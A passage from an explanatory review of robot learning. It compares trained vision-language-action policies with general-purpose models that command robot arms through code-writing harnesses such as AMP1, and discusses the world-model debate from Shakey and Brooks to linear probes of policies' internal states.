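The opposing argument comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", and Goldberg himself sets it out in the abstract for Penn Engineering's *CIS Seminar* (2025). Sutton observed that in many fields, general methods that learn from data have overtaken systems built on human expertise. This happened with walking robots in the underground competition, where Lee and colleagues' learned policy replaced an engineered controller that the same team had used before. But the policy wasn't purely learned, because it adjusted a stepping rhythm that engineers had designed.

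Years of reading are also a poor measure of how much data robots need. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would gather 100,000 years of experience in a decade, but if they all sorted parcels, most of it would be of little use in a kitchen. The scaling results suggest that 1,600 varied demonstrations can be enough for a simple task, and most of π0.5's training examples came from other robots and the web. The main shortage is of varied data, and nobody has worked out how many years it would take to collect enough.

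### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot who once argued that robots need little internal representation, thinks humanoid robots will not become dexterous by learning from the videos of people that developers collect. His reason, given in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), is that video doesn't record touch. Two videos of a hand lifting a mug may look identical even though one mug is full and the hand is squeezing much harder. More such video wouldn't supply the missing information.

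π0.7 is a partial counterexample. Its inputs are camera images and joint positions, with no touch sensors, and it can still fold shirts, peel vegetables and make espresso. It may be able to detect some contact indirectly. If a gripper receives a command to close and stops halfway, for instance, there is probably something in it. Lee and colleagues' robot also relied on its joints to detect what the ground was doing. Physical Intelligence has separately reported that robot models get better at learning from human video as they grow.

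But π0.7 was trained mostly on robot recordings, which include joint positions, so it doesn't show that video alone would be enough. Its robots all have simple two-fingered grippers, whereas Brooks's argument is about humanlike dexterity. Tasks such as turning a key within one hand or finding a coin in a pocket depend much more on touch. Generalist AI partly agrees with him, since it built its devices so that people can feel what they are handling. That makes the demonstrations more natural, but the robot can learn directly from the forces only if the devices record them and the robot can sense them.

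### What data covers quickly and slowly

Data covers variation quickly when a limited number of examples can represent the rest. Friction, lighting and the position of a mug vary continuously, so a policy that works at many points in the range will probably work at the points between them. The same seems roughly true of rooms and of different objects of a familiar kind, which is why training on a few dozen bottles or a hundred homes helped policies generalise so well.

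New kinds of object and new tasks take longer because they don't lie along such a range. Practising with mugs and bowls teaches a robot little about how to hold a corkscrew. There are also far too many combinations to demonstrate. A hundred objects, a hundred places and 20 actions make 200,000 possible tasks. A robot that can recombine what it has learned doesn't need to practise them all, and the results for π0.7 suggest that recombination has begun to work.

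Collecting data on rare situations takes even longer. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of unusual event, such as a cockroach in a glass, and each occurs once in 100,000 jobs. A robot would encounter one of these events in about 1% of its jobs. But a random collection of 76,000 jobs, the number of successful demonstrations in DROID, would contain no examples of about 47% of these kinds. Collecting an average of 50 examples of each kind would take five million jobs.

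Developers could stage the rare events instead of waiting for them, but they would have to think of each one first. Simulation helps when the event is physical, such as picking up a mug that is heavier than it looks. It helps less when a guest doesn't want a glass that has had a cockroach in it, because somebody has to program the simulator to count serving that glass as a failure.

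## What changes when a general-purpose AI model commands the arm directly?

Robot data contain few examples of rare situations, but a general-purpose AI model has already learned about many of them from text and images. Fine-tuning such a model on robot data can make that knowledge less usable, as the emoji experiments showed. If the model could command an arm without any robot training, it would keep its knowledge intact but would still have to turn it into movement.

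### SayCan and Code as Policies

The language models of 2022 couldn't control an arm, so Google's roboticists gave one a set of ready-made skills to choose from. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, note that a language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless advice for a robot that doesn't have one. Their system, SayCan, therefore scores each skill for both usefulness and feasibility:

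score = p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

The first factor is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description ℓ as the next step of the instruction i. The second is the probability that the robot would complete the skill (c) from its present state s, which a separate network estimates after reinforcement learning. Suppose the robot has to clean up a spill and can't see a sponge. The scores might look like this:

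| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the sponge" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| "Find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| "Go to the table" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model alone would have had the robot pick up a sponge that wasn't there. SayCan looks for one first, then scores all the skills again for the next step. In a real kitchen, adding the feasibility estimate nearly doubled performance. But the robot had a fixed list of 551 skills, and the language model couldn't change how any of them worked. If the skill for picking up a pan gripped the rim, information that the pan was hot would not have changed the grip.

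*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave the model finer control by having it write a program. To "move the coke can a bit to the right", SayCan would need a trained skill for moving things a bit to the right. The program instead closes the gripper on the can, reads the gripper's position, adds a small amount to one coordinate, moves there and lets go. When told to repeat a movement faster, the model doubled the speed.

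These programs could contain loops that responded to camera input, but the model wrote each program before the robot moved and didn't revise it while it ran. If the can fell over in a way the program didn't handle, the robot would keep following the program.

### How AMP1 works

In an agentic manipulation policy, a general-purpose model commands the arm directly throughout the task. Bagherieh and colleagues built one called AMP1, the Apple system that did much better than trained policies on RoboLab-120. It consists of an ordinary commercial or open model and a harness, the software that connects the model to the cameras and the arm.

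The model acts by writing and running short pieces of Python code. In one simulated episode, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took eight turns to put a banana in a bowl:

- It looked at the scene, read the instruction and listed the objects that the harness had detected.
- It fitted a box around the banana to find its long axis. Because a banana is curved, the average position of its points may lie outside the fruit, so the model aimed for the nearest point on the banana itself.
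- It previewed the movement. A collision check showed that the gripper would touch the table, so the model raised the grasp slightly before moving.
- It checked the wrist camera, saw the banana between the fingers, closed the gripper and lifted.
- The gripper reading then changed, which the model took as a sign that the banana had slipped or rotated. It estimated that the fruit now hung about 7 centimetres below the gripper, located the bowl again and carried the banana high enough to clear the rim.

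A trained policy also receives new images as it works, but its demonstrations may not include a slipping banana.

The basic harness has no functions for grasping, pushing or placing. The model specifies where the gripper should be at particular times and whether it should be open. Conventional software then calculates the joint movements and rejects any that are impossible or too fast.

### Results on real arms

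AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials on the same 12 tasks where FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 failed more often than they succeeded. The table shows six of the tasks, with nine trials each. The times are averages over successful trials with error recovery.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1 without error recovery | AMP1's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube and the banana in the bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 182 s |
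| Put all the lemons and the orange on the plate | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 190 s |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in the bin | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 403 s |
| Pack the canned food into the bin | 2 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 208 s |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 2 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 484 s |
| Cover each cube with a cup, then uncover the yellow one | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 226 s |
| All 12 tasks (108 trials) | 30 | 49 | 104 | 94 | 280 s |

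Unlike the trained policies, AMP1 was allowed to recover from controller errors. Under the policies' stricter rule, it still succeeded in 94 trials, so recovery explains only a small part of the overall gap. Recovery does explain AMP1's lead at packing cans, where its successes fell from nine to three under that rule.

AMP1 also had depth measurements, camera calibration and software that built a three-dimensional model of the scene. This extra sensing probably isn't the main reason for its success, since Opus 5.5 still completed about three-quarters of RoboLab-120 attempts with camera images alone. The motion software may matter more, because it uses the kind of conventional engineering Goldberg recommends to bring the gripper to a given point, whereas a trained policy has to learn how to do this from demonstrations. Apple didn't test a version in which the model had to set the joints itself.

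On RoboLab-120, AMP1 reached its 85.6% success rate with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and vague instructions lowered this only to 84.0%. After setting aside the benchmark's faults and a few requests that Google's safety filter blocked, Bagherieh and colleagues attributed 47 of the 1,200 attempts to mistakes by AMP1. The model misread the instruction in four and misperceived an object in three. The other 40 were execution errors, in which it ran out of time, dropped something, hit something or failed to release an object.

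Other teams have had similar success. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports success rates of at least 80% in seven of eight real-robot set-ups. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra commanded a simulated gripper and succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts at tasks that required memory, compared with 60.8% for the best trained policy on the public leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra also matched or exceeded a human reference score on every task that involved tracking hidden objects, although the people used a different interface. Unlike the policies that failed the hidden-ball test, a general-purpose model can keep earlier images in its context.

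### Putting the bowl on the plate

In the bowl task, the bowl lay upside down on top of a bin. It was too wide for the gripper, and the fingers couldn't get under its edge. In one trial, the model moved the plate instead, gripping it by the rim and sliding it against the side of the bin. After checking that its push would send the bowl towards the plate, the model pushed the bowl across the bin until the bowl fell onto the plate.

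In another trial, the model slid the bowl until its rim stuck out over the edge of the bin, then gripped the rim. Neither the prompt nor the harness contained either solution. The model predicted in its written plan, before the arm pushed the bowl, that the bowl would drop onto the plate. This resembled the technical reasoning that Osiurak and Badets describe in people. The prediction was sometimes wrong. AMP1 failed twice at this task, both times because the bowl rolled off the table.

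Apple selected these examples, and such manoeuvres are uncommon. The model wrote code for pushing in only 4% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120. It more often used routine methods, such as measuring a container before putting something in it (66%). In 34% of attempts, its reasoning mentioned gripping an object by the handle or stem. The policies in the hot-pan test rarely gripped the handle, even when the instruction named it. The model may have chosen handles because they are narrow rather than because it knew what they were for, but it could at least connect the idea of a handle with a place to put the gripper.

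### Stronger models and ready-made grasps

Bagherieh and colleagues ran 13 models in the same harness on RoboLab-120. Success rates ranged from 12.8% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, to 85.6% with Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5 reached 82.8%, while the older Opus 4.5 reached 35.2%. More reasoning raised every model's success rate, by 2.3 percentage points for Gemini 4 Argon and 17.2 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5.

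The researchers also tried an assistive harness, which added routines that could plan and carry out a grasp or placement on request. These routines raised the success of the six weakest models by up to 17.6 points but lowered that of the four strongest by up to 7.5 points.

The routines were imperfect but better than a weak model's own attempts. They seem to have hindered a strong model by hiding what went wrong. If a grasp slipped, the routine retried automatically and eventually reported only success or failure. A strong model that controlled each movement could detect the slip and choose a different grip. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't vary how much the routines reported, which would have tested it more directly.

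### RoboDojo and learning from practice

AMP1 did much worse at first on *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated two-arm tasks and a smaller set of real-robot tasks. The simulated tasks test precision, memory, long sequences, unfamiliar scenes and open-ended instructions. These tasks are also hard for trained policies, and in the real-robot tests π0 succeeded in 1.7% of attempts on average.

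Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave GPT-6 Astra control of the simulated arms. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 trained policies then on the leaderboard, although unlike them it received a written guide to each task. It completed 60% of attempts to arrange digits into the largest number, a task on which no trained policy exceeded 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best trained policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

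With Opus 5.5 and camera images alone, AMP1 succeeded in 26.4% of attempts. Bagherieh and colleagues then let it practise each task up to 48 times on varying layouts, with no feedback except whether each attempt had succeeded. After every four attempts, the model reviewed the recordings and updated a folder of notes and code that it could read in later attempts. Its weights did not change, but success on new layouts rose to 84.1%, compared with 68.9% for the leaderboard's best entry.

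In one task, the robot had to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. The instruction didn't mention that the tile had to be the right way up. By comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, the model detected that the symbol was upside down in the failed one and determined which end of the face-down tile was the top. After another round of practice and one further correction, its success rate on new layouts had risen from 10% to 100%. A person would probably have matched the other tiles without being told, so the model learned from practice something that common sense might have supplied.

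Reaching 84.1% may have taken 240 practice attempts per task, because the researchers repeated the whole process five times for each task and kept the folder that performed best on a separate set of layouts.

A better test of generalisation is whether what the model learned from some tasks helped it with others. In a separate experiment, it attempted each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and kept only notes that might be useful in general. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve, which it had not yet tried, had risen from 24% to 47%. The notes covered the robot's coordinate frames and physical limits, ways to manage without depth measurements, and code for grasping and placing. Much of what the model had lacked was therefore knowledge of this particular body. Adolph's infants similarly had to relearn their limits when they began to crawl or walk.

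Experience doesn't always help. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo and found no clear benefit from demonstrations or from a library of operations the system had written for itself. Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration lowered Astra's overall success. These results may differ from AMP1's because AMP1 could compare its successes with its failures, whereas a demonstration shows one way to succeed. But the studies also used different models and harnesses.

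### Slow reactions

AMP1's successful real trials took 280 seconds on average. The arm moved for only 69 of those seconds, and the other 211 were spent on the model's reasoning, running its code and processing images. All three systems always put the cube and the banana in the bowl, but π0.5 took 26 seconds, FLUX 3 Action took 30 and AMP1 took 182.

The tests did not penalise the time the model spent reasoning, because the five-minute limit in the real trials excluded it and the simulators paused for it. AMP1 also can't change a movement once it has started, so if somebody nudged the mug as the gripper approached, the model would detect this only after the movement ended. Most of the test scenes were static. Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-6 Astra missing an object on a moving conveyor belt, though either poor aim or slow reactions could cause such an error.

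Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student interviewed in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), doubts that Astra will take over robotics because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that their system isn't yet practical, but argue that speeding up a capable system will be easier than fixing an unreliable one. To speed it up, they suggest reusing code, planning the next movement during the current one, or training a smaller model on AMP1's recordings. On RoboDojo, reusing saved code halved the number of calls to the model.

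Developers can also combine the two kinds of system. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports better overall results in several manipulation studies when Astra worked with trained policies, for instance by reviewing the movements they proposed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry that used a trained policy for most tasks and Astra for 14 where that policy was weak. Astra averaged 0.639 on these tasks, compared with 0.108 for the trained policy. The team chose them partly because Astra had done better on them in earlier tests, so the comparison doesn't show which system is better in general.

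### How much depends on the harness?

Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than any change to the harness. That is true for most changes they tried within AMP1, but harnesses built by different teams vary much more.

The AMP1 paper compares its system with Astranomy, an NVIDIA system built around GPT-6 Astra. Astranomy reached 74.8% on RoboLab-120 with Astra, but only 25.3% on a set of 30 tasks with Opus 5.5. AMP1 reached 84.7% on the same 30 tasks with Opus 5.5. The 59-point difference between the two systems running Opus 5.5 is larger than the 48-point difference between Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.5 within AMP1.

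In Astranomy, the model commands one small movement at a time and can't run code, while AMP1's model can program a whole trajectory and edit a model of the scene. Any of these differences could be responsible. The small steps are also expensive. Astranomy costs $36.40 per attempt with Astra, while AMP1 costs $1.39 with Opus 5.5. Another Astra system, described in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), succeeded in 57.1% of attempts on RoboLab-120, and in 69.2% with ten times the usual budget.

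Wang and colleagues changed the harness step by step while keeping the model, Astra, fixed. Its score on RoboDojo, which gives partial credit, rose from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100. One useful change was to stop every movement after about 0.8 seconds to give the model new visual feedback. The motion-planning software had occasionally sent the arm on a wild detour, and in the original harness the model received no visual feedback until the movement had finished. Zhang and colleagues had described some of Astra's failures as limits in its "physical commonsense", but acknowledged that the interface might be the cause. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the interface was at least partly responsible.

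### Why does a better model help here but not in a VLA?

Newer and larger models did much better in AMP1. In VLM4VLA, however, a vision-language model's score on general visual tests predicted its success as a trained policy on only one of three benchmarks.

One likely reason is that AMP1 leaves the model's weights alone and gives it time to reason. A VLA has to express the same knowledge through movements learned from robot data. If robot training makes most of a VLM's knowledge unusable, as it did in GrinningFace, starting with a more knowledgeable VLM hardly helps.

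The division of labour also differs, because conventional software handles much of the execution for AMP1. In the formula S = c × e, c is the chance of a right choice and e is the chance of executing it successfully. Suppose a better model raises c from 40% to 90%. If e is 95%, success rises from 38% to about 86%, but if e is 30%, it rises only from 12% to 27%. Poor execution would therefore make better models look less useful, but it wouldn't make them score below weaker ones, as they did on two of VLM4VLA's benchmarks. Chance and the simplicity of the tasks may account for those results.

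The two studies also measured different things. VLM4VLA compared nine models by their answers to questions about images. Apple compared models that differed in age, size and developer. To do well in AMP1, a model also has to write code, calculate positions and diagnose its own failures. Nobody has shown that scores on visual questions would predict success in AMP1 either.

GPT-5.5 understood IMBench's tasks far better than it performed them. On RoboDojo, it succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts, compared with 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra using the same interface. GPT-5.5's knowledge of what everyday objects are for is presumably almost as good as Astra's, so a difference in that knowledge is unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap. Williams points instead to a jump in spatial reasoning, which was already visible in the detailed 3D models that Astra could make. Common-sense knowledge may be necessary for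 many of these tasks, but a model also has to locate objects to within a centimetre or so and detect when a movement has missed.

Researchers could test these explanations by training the open models from Apple's comparison as VLAs on identical robot data. In AMP1, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next succeeded in 64.9% of attempts and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 12.8%. If both performed equally well as VLAs on the same tasks, the difference between the studies would come from how a VLA uses its model rather than the choice of models or tests.

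## Does a robot need an internal representation of the world?

AMP1 had access to earlier images, whereas the policies that failed the hidden-ball test kept no record of them. Roboticists were already debating in the 1980s whether a robot needs such a record and what form it should take.

### Shakey's symbolic world model

Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, between about 1966 and 1972. It was the first general-purpose mobile robot that could reason about its own actions. Its world consisted of a few rooms with doors, light switches and objects it could push.

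Shakey's software described these surroundings in a symbolic world model, a list of logical statements such as On(block, platform). Its planner, STRIPS, also had a description of each action, which specified what must be true beforehand and what the action would change. Suppose an operator typed "push the block off the platform". A simplified plan might look like this:

| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
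|---|---|---|
| Push the ramp to the platform | The robot is beside the ramp | The ramp is at the platform |
| Roll up the ramp | The ramp is at the platform | The robot is on the platform |
| Push the block | The robot and the block are on the platform | The block is on the floor |

The planner searches for such a sequence before the robot moves, so the plan can include a ramp that the camera can't see. But the plan is reliable only if the model is accurate. If somebody moves the ramp, the old statement stays in the list until the robot looks again and corrects it.

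### Brooks's argument against world models

Rodney Brooks rejected this design in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". Traditional AI, he wrote elsewhere, had come to accept that a robot needs a model of separate objects, "tracked and identified over time". He was building insect-like robots that wandered and avoided obstacles without one. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply published in the same journal volume, breaks Brooks's theory into five claims:

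1. Behaviour divides into skills, such as avoiding obstacles, collecting cans or chopping vegetables. Each skill has its own sensing and control, and several can run at once.
2. Engineers can build a complex creature step by step, by making simple skills reliable and then adding harder ones on top.
3. The surroundings contain more of the information a skill needs than researchers had assumed. A robot can look again whenever it needs to know something, so it hardly ever has to maintain a model.
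4. Each skill needs only a small part of that information. To find a door, a robot may need to detect only a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the right arrangement.
5. The hardest problem is deciding which skill should take over at each moment. A built-in order of priority, together with what the robot senses, should be enough to settle this.

If all five are true, a robot that looks in the right place at the right time can behave sensibly without planning ahead. As Kirsh puts it, "representation can be exchanged for control". A can-collecting robot, for example, might move its hand when the image stops shifting and a streak of red appears, without needing an internal statement that there is a can in front of it.

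The title of Brooks's paper *Intelligence without Representation* overstates his position. A historical review with the same title quotes him as noting that critics often accused the paper of "advocating absolutely no representation". Kirsh points out that Brooks's robots had many wires whose signals varied with edges in the image or movements of the hand. If such signals count as representations, the robots had internal representations too.

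Kirsh reads Brooks as criticising symbolic representation, whose parts can be recombined. Unlike a detector that responds to a red streak, a robot with the concept "red" can apply it to a can, a mug or an apple, and can consider whether an object it hasn't seen might be red.

### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh accepts that perception can guide a surprising amount of behaviour. In a jigsaw puzzle, a player can tell from the pieces and the gap whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never causes trouble later. The player needs a well-trained eye but doesn't need to plan. Kirsh argues that perception alone is not enough for five other kinds of activity:

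- dealing with other people, which often requires predicting what they will do
- preparing for events that the robot can't yet sense
- following advice or a recipe, which somebody else has expressed from a different point of view
- solving problems, such as rearranging a refrigerator to make room for a pot
- creative activities such as conversation and mime, which the surroundings don't dictate.

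Making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring may need little more than perception, but somebody also has to put out enough cups for the guests and arrange them so that the tray stays stable on the way to the parlour.

Kirsh also doubts that a skill will generalise if it depends on narrow cues, which in a trained policy would be shortcuts. A robot that picks up Coke cans should also be able to pick up a coffee cup, but a controller that relies on a red streak and a shiny circle will not detect the cup. Identifying a door by its corners has the same weakness, because the method fails on a different kind of door.

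A suitable grasp depends on an object's weight, hardness and smoothness as well as its shape. A robot that stored grasps instead of calculating them would need a table of 100,000 entries to cover 100 shapes and ten levels of each of the other properties. Kirsh thinks it more likely that a system works out properties such as an object's centre of mass and uses them to calculate a grasp. These would be representations, although not concepts that the system could use in reasoning.

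Brooks's strongest practical objection is that consulting an organised memory takes too long in a changing world. Kirsh replies that people choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds when they speak, so using concepts can be fast.

Much of Kirsh's case rests on the difficulty of imagining how else a robot could do these things. Trained networks have weakened that part of his case, because policies trained on a few dozen bottles can handle new ones even though nobody designed a representation of bottles for them. But the networks may have developed their own intermediate representations during training, in which case their success would support Kirsh.

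### Absent and abstract objects

In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) call the tasks that are hardest for Brooks's approach "representation-hungry". In some, the object is absent, imaginary or merely possible, so it can't affect the robot's sensors. In others, the object is present but the relevant property is abstract. A request for "Anna's mug" is an example, because Anna's mugs need not share a shape or colour.

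This argument still allows for many robots without world models. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, considers Brooks's approach promising even for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious or human-like ones. Whether a kitchen robot needs a world model depends on the task.

Brooks's approach works well for reaching for a visible mug. Suppose the gripper starts 20 centimetres from the mug and moves half of the remaining distance after each new image, so that it is 10 centimetres away, then 5, then 2.5. If somebody nudges the mug, the next image shows its new position and the gripper changes course. A stored position would add nothing, and if the robot relied on it instead of the camera, the gripper could miss a mug that had moved.

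Now suppose the robot saw somebody put the mug in one of ten identical cupboards and close the door. With no record of what it had seen or done, it would open cupboards at random, including those it had already checked, and would need ten attempts on average. If it left each door open, the open doors would serve as an external memory of where it had looked, and the average would fall to 5.5. But the closed doors all look the same, so to go straight to the right cupboard, the robot must retain something from the earlier image.

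A saved photograph or a lasting pattern of activity in a neural network could serve the same purpose as Shakey's list of statements. The example therefore supports Clark and Toribio but doesn't settle the dispute over symbols.

### What counts as a representation?

Kirsh remarked that nobody was quite sure how to define representation, and philosophers still disagree. For a robot, three conditions make a reasonable working test. Take a pattern of internal activity that supposedly represents the mug as being behind the box:

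- The pattern carries information about the mug. It tends to occur when the mug is behind the box and not when the mug is elsewhere.
- The robot's behaviour depends on the pattern. If researchers changed the pattern and nothing else, the robot would reach somewhere else.
- The pattern can be wrong. If somebody secretly takes the mug away, the pattern remains and the robot still looks behind the box.

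A state inside a robot must do more than carry information to count as a representation, because many states carry information by accident. A motor's temperature indicates how long the arm has been working, but it doesn't help guide the arm if nothing in the robot responds to it. The possibility of error also matters, because a representation indicates how the world is taken to be, and the world may have changed.

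Shakey's statements clearly met these conditions, because engineers wrote them and the planner used them. A trained policy's internal state is thousands of unlabelled numbers, so researchers need other ways to find out what it contains.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to test what information they can read from it. The network itself doesn't change. To find out whether a policy's activity indicates that the gripper is holding a bowl, researchers record the activity at many moments, label each moment "held" or "not held", and fit the formula

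p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the activity, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability p. Suppose h has only two numbers, the weights are 3 and −4, and b is −1. If h is (2, 1), the total is 1 and p is about 73%, so the probe's answer is "held". If h is (1, 1), the total is −2 and p is about 12%, so the answer is "not held".

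Researchers keep the probe simple so that it can't compute much itself. A large network could learn from the raw camera image to detect whether the robot is holding a bowl, but that would show nothing about the policy. If a weighted sum of the policy's activity is enough to detect this, the activity must already contain the information in an accessible form.

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. If the robot holds the bowl in only 5% of the recorded moments, a probe that always outputs "not held" will be right 95% of the time. A probe may also detect something that merely coincides with the fact it is meant to test. If every recording ends with the bowl on the plate, a probe for "the bowl is on the plate" might detect only that the arm has nearly finished the task.

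Even a perfect probe tests only the first of the three conditions. To find out whether behaviour depends on the information, researchers have to change something and watch what the robot does.

### Reading OpenVLA's internal activity

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) with seven billion parameters. They recorded five successful attempts by OpenVLA at each of ten simulated LIBERO tasks in which a robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. At every moment, software labelled whether statements such as on(bowl, plate), grasped(bowl) and should-move-towards(plate) were true.

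The team trained two probes on each of 33 layers of the network, one for objects and their relations and one for the state of the action. They tested the probes on attempts not used for training. In most layers, both probes were more than 90% accurate.

Some of that accuracy may come from statements that are nearly always false, since Lu and colleagues discarded a statement only if it was true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time. However, this can't explain the whole result, because the probes did much worse on the first layer, where always giving the most common answer would have worked as well as on later layers.

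The tasks were also very similar. The robot always picked up a bowl and took it to the plate, and most objects never moved from their usual places. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made probing easier. They had expected information about objects to appear in earlier layers than information about actions, but found no such pattern, perhaps because the probes did well at almost every layer.

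Lu and colleagues connected the probes to DIARC, a symbolic reasoning system, which receives the statements as the robot moves. DIARC could use them to detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is supposedly on a plate and in a drawer at once. Its list of statements looks much like Shakey's. Shakey's planner used its list to choose actions, but Lu and colleagues didn't test whether OpenVLA's actions depend on the patterns that the probes read.

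They didn't test for error either, and recordings of successful attempts offer few chances to do so. A better test would be an attempt where the bowl slips out of the gripper. If the probe's output stayed "held" and the arm carried on to the plate with an empty gripper, the pattern would look much more like a representation.

### Asking for a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested what policies do with the information in an instruction. They took tasks such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", kept the same scene of six objects, and asked for the milk instead. The milk was visible and within reach, and had appeared in the training data.

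They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two WAMs, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, on LIBERO-Object, the LIBERO tasks that differ in which object must be moved. They also tested the VLAs in six real scenes. The table shows how often each policy clearly approached or tried to handle either object, and how often it completed the task it had not been asked to do.

| Policy | Setting | Went for the named object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
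|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5 | Real arm | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real arm | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A robot that chose among the six objects at random would go for the named one about 17% of the time, so every policy did worse than chance. The policies could recognise and grasp the objects, but they picked up the one that usually went with the scene.

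#### Sensitivity to language

The policies did make some use of language. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the object names in the instructions with random nouns, or replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. The next table shows how often π0.5 still completed the original task in each of LIBERO's four task sets.

| Set of tasks | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
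|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |

The Goal tasks all share the same scene, so a policy can't infer the task from the picture. Replacing the instructions with random sentences reduced the success of all four policies on these tasks to 12% or less. This suggests that the policies learned to rely on the instruction only where their training required it, and otherwise relied on the scene.

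Jiang and colleagues then applied each policy's own output stage to its intermediate layers, to see what movement each layer would have led to. Naming another visible object changed these movements more than naming an object that wasn't there, and a random sentence changed them most. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one successful attempt per policy. It also measures only how much the movement changed, not whether it changed towards the milk.

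#### Probing for the new target

Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the newly named object almost perfectly, before and after fine-tuning on these tasks. The policies still encoded information about the milk while the arm reached for the ketchup.

This result shows only that fine-tuning hadn't erased the word "milk", not that the policy had connected it with the carton on the table. The probes used the network's activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, which included "milk", so a probe could succeed even if the network did little more than pass the word along.

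The same activity also showed, with nearly perfect accuracy, which scene the robot was in. No word in the instruction identifies the scene, so camera information must have reached the activity at the words' positions.

#### Attention to words and objects

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the instruction contributed to the movements. The part of these networks that produces actions draws on the image, the instruction and the robot's joint positions through attention, which gives each source a weight. They multiplied each weight by the information it applied to, added up the results across the network, and calculated each source's share of the total.

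The instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% for π0.5 on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real arm, and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-arm tasks. For GR00T N1.7, it ranged from about 12% to 23.4%. Images or joint positions contributed more.

An instruction with a small share can still have a large influence, since a single word can be enough to decide between six objects. A larger share also didn't go with much better behaviour. π0.5's instruction share was more than twice as high on LIBERO as on the real arm, but the model went for the named object at similar rates, 13.0% on LIBERO and 10.8% on the real arm.

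Attention can also show which part of the image a word is linked to. When Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, π0.5's attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked it up. This is a single example, and an imperfect one because both names contain "sauce", but it shows what a failed connection between word and object might look like.

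#### From grouping by object to grouping by scene

Fine-tuning changed how the policies organised this information. Jiang and colleagues plotted π0.5's activity for 60 combinations of scene and instruction on two-dimensional maps, where similar patterns appear close together. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object clustered together regardless of scene. Afterwards, the first layer still grouped them by object, but the middle layers grouped them mainly by scene. Activity in the final layer was more scattered, with some grouping by object.

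Maps of this kind can distort distances, so the team also measured the change. They broke the activity down into 12 recurring patterns and calculated how much of each pattern's variation only the scene could explain:

U(scene) = R²(scene and object) − R²(object)

R² is the share of the variation that the listed factors explain. If scene and object together explain 90% of a pattern's variation, and the object alone explains 20%, the scene's unique contribution is 70%. Subtracting the share explained by the scene alone gives the object's unique contribution. Fine-tuning increased the scene's contribution and reduced the object's for all 12 patterns in every analysed layer from the second onwards.

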